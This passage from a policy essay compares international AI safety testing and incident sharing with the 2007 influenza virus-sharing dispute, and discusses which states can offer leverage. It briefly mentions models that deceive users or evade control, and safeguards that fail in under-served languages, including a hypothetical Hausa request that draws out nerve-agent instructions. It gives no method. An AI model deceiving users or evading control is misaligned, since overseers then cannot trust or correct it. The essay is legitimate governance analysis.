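| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Mostly | Requests in other languages |
| Attacks on widely used software | Mostly | Little, apart from a second look |
| A model that deceives its users or evades control | Mostly, as far as anyone can test for it | A second look with different methods |
| Attacks on systems built for one country | No | Knowledge of the system, and a safe copy of it |
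| Safeguards that fail in an under-served language | Only if the testers speak it well | Fluent speakers who know how people ask |
| Dangerous advice on local illnesses or laws | No | Doctors, lawyers and others who know the right answer |

The risks that governments discuss most are in the first three rows, where excluded states have least to offer. The fourth row may be their best case on security grounds. The UK institute tests hacking ability on an imitation company network, which is a sensible stand-in for an ordinary firm but a poor one for India's digital payment system or the software that controls a dam in Ethiopia. Engineers who run such a system could build a realistic copy and test whether a new model can break into it. They would have good reason to keep the copy secret, so a foreign institute could not easily run the test for them. But the result would matter mainly to their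 own country, which limits what others would offer in exchange for it.

The comparison is stronger after a model's release. Monitoring AI incidents is more like disease surveillance, since a new kind of misuse could first appear in any country, and an early report would help the others. This similarity is limited for a closed model, because the developer runs it on servers it controls and can see a problem in Nairobi from San Francisco. Nobody has that view of an open-weight model, and each country that uses one sees only its own incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

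The weakest-link comparison holds fairly well for open-weight models, and a country that tracked incidents carefully would have information that the British and American governments lacked. But it would want early access to closed American models in return, and the developers of those models have no particular need for reports about other developers' models. Governments might need them, since an American official worried about Chinese models could find reports from Indonesian or Kenyan hospitals very useful.

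Coverage of developers is also a weakest-link good, because careful testing of American models does not help if a developer elsewhere releases a more dangerous model untested. But this gives leverage only to countries with frontier developers, and most excluded states have none.

### What AI has in place of WHO

By 2007 WHO had a laboratory network, an assembly of nearly every state and revised health regulations that were about to take effect. AI has counterparts to most of these, but they are spread across organisations with different members.

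| Function | Influenza | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | GISRS, to which countries send viruses | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which no developer has to send a model |
| Political forum | World Health Assembly | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Scientific advice | WHO's collaborating centres and expert groups | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
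| Duty to warn others | International Health Regulations | Voluntary promises, and national rules for developers |
| Contracts with companies | SMTA2 | Separate memoranda between companies and governments |

The testing network is small and voluntary, and most of its ten members are rich, but it has existing work to build on. Non-profit groups around the world already use the UK institute's testing tools, and Britain has often helped other countries set up institutes (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Shared methods matter because a government will trust another country's results only if it knows how the tests were done.

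By contrast, every state can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue, so the excluded states would be a large majority there, but the Dialogue has no laboratories or models. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) presents it as the natural place for a bargain much like the one over influenza. States would accept binding rules on a few extreme risks, such as loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological attacks, in return for help with computing power and open models. The rules would apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that had also shown unusual abilities. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject any binding regime that appears to keep them from getting technology that others already have.

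His precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which traded limits on weapons for a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. He acknowledges that much of the Global South thinks rich states did not keep that promise. His plan offers access to technology but no part in testing, so even if it succeeded, most states would still have to learn about the dangers of new models from others.

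On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year looks very short, given that the influenza agreement took four and the talks on other pathogens have already missed one deadline, even though both began with an organisation and a network in place.

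Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An excluded state could use the text to ask Anthropic or OpenAI for alerts, but "where appropriate" lets the companies decide on testing, and the US government has made no commitments under it.

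Developers and governments also disagree about where a stronger agreement should be made. At the G7 summit in France in June, days after the export-control order, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition that would set binding rules and give members structured access to advanced models. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions, proposes a framework centred on the UN. British MPs hope for a global convention in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, but Britain could hardly promise other countries powers over models when it lacks those powers itself.

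Competing forums can help a weak state if rivals bid for its support, but they hurt it when a powerful state can move the discussion to whichever forum suits it. In 2007 the United States could oppose Indonesia's proposals but had no comparable body to take the matter to. Its recent health agreements with individual African countries show how much easier it has become to take such matters elsewhere.

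However, WHO's advantages are easy to exaggerate, which is the best argument that AI institutions could catch up. WHO had no standard contracts with vaccine makers when Indonesia stopped sharing viruses. Negotiators created them during the dispute, then made signing them a condition of getting the viruses.

AI's institutions cannot copy that last step yet. WHO could set terms because its laboratories had something that companies wanted. The AI testing network has nothing that developers must get from it, so it has no opportunity to ask them to sign terms.

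Stauffacher suggests that countries recognise each other's assessments of AI models. If the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the network's other members accepted a single evaluation for sale in all their markets, developers could replace several tests with one. That could perhaps give them a commercial reason to submit to the evaluation, and the members could admit testers from countries such as Brazil or Nigeria on agreed terms. The plan would need laws that require a test, which most members do not have. The United States, also a member, would probably resist giving foreign testers a role in approving American products.

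### Whom withholding harms

Holbrooke and Garrett called Indonesia's refusal morally reprehensible because it put people everywhere at risk. Many of those people had no part in the dispute. A pandemic that spread unnoticed from Java would have killed people in Nigeria and Bolivia, who had no better claim on vaccines than Indonesians did. The chance of this was small in any one year, but nobody could have undone the harm.

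Unlike withholding virus samples, closing a market to an AI product mostly harms the developer and the state's own people. Those people can usually switch to another product and, at least in a democracy, hold their government to account. A government can also reverse its decision quickly, as Indonesia did with Grok. If closing a market is morally comparable to anything in the influenza dispute, it is closer to boycotting a vaccine company than to refusing to share a virus.

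The contrast is weaker where people rely on the product. A ban could take a diagnostic tool from a hospital or a defensive tool from a bank. An attacker who got into that bank might then reach its partners in other countries. A government could reduce these harms by exempting medical and security uses, or by blocking new versions while leaving existing ones in place.

Withholding incident reports is much harder to justify. Suppose police in one country discover that somebody has used an open-weight model to plan a biological attack, and their government keeps the method secret until it gets a seat in pre-deployment testing. Other countries would face the same threat unprepared, and the poorest would probably be the least able to cope. Such a case is plausible. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October that rogue actors were interested in using AI for attacks and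 biological weapons. Reports of more serious incidents might give a government more leverage, but withholding them would also be worse.

Indonesia's supporters would answer that this places the whole duty on the weaker party. Rich countries asked for samples in the name of global solidarity and then bought the vaccine for themselves, and years of polite complaint had changed very little. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government cut off every foreign hospital, bank and power company from two models, then restored the stronger one to Americans first. Indonesia's policy was as understandable as a state's decision to secure its own systems first. Anyone who condemns a poor state for withholding a warning should apply the same standard to a rich state that keeps quiet about a flaw in software everyone uses.

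This is a strong argument against hypocrisy, but it does not justify harming third parties, because a Bolivian patient is responsible for neither Washington's policy nor Jakarta's. It also matters whether a threat has a reasonable chance of working, since a state that endangers others and gains nothing has no defence. Threatening to withhold incident reports is unlikely to work, because developers already see most of what happens on their own models.

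Indonesia's proposed contract of November 2007 suggests a fairer line, since it restricted only commercial use and left diagnosis unrestricted. An excluded state could likewise share every warning about a dangerous incident immediately and unconditionally, while bargaining over sales, government contracts and licences for its data. Developers and their home governments could follow the same rule by warning every affected country of a serious flaw, at the latest when a fix is ready, while deciding carefully who may use or test the model.

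Some information is fair to bargain with only in part. A state may fairly use a private set of Hausa test questions as leverage. But if the set includes a request that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, withholding that request leaves a flaw the state knows about open to anyone else who finds it. The state could report that request to the developer immediately and keep the rest of the questions for negotiation.
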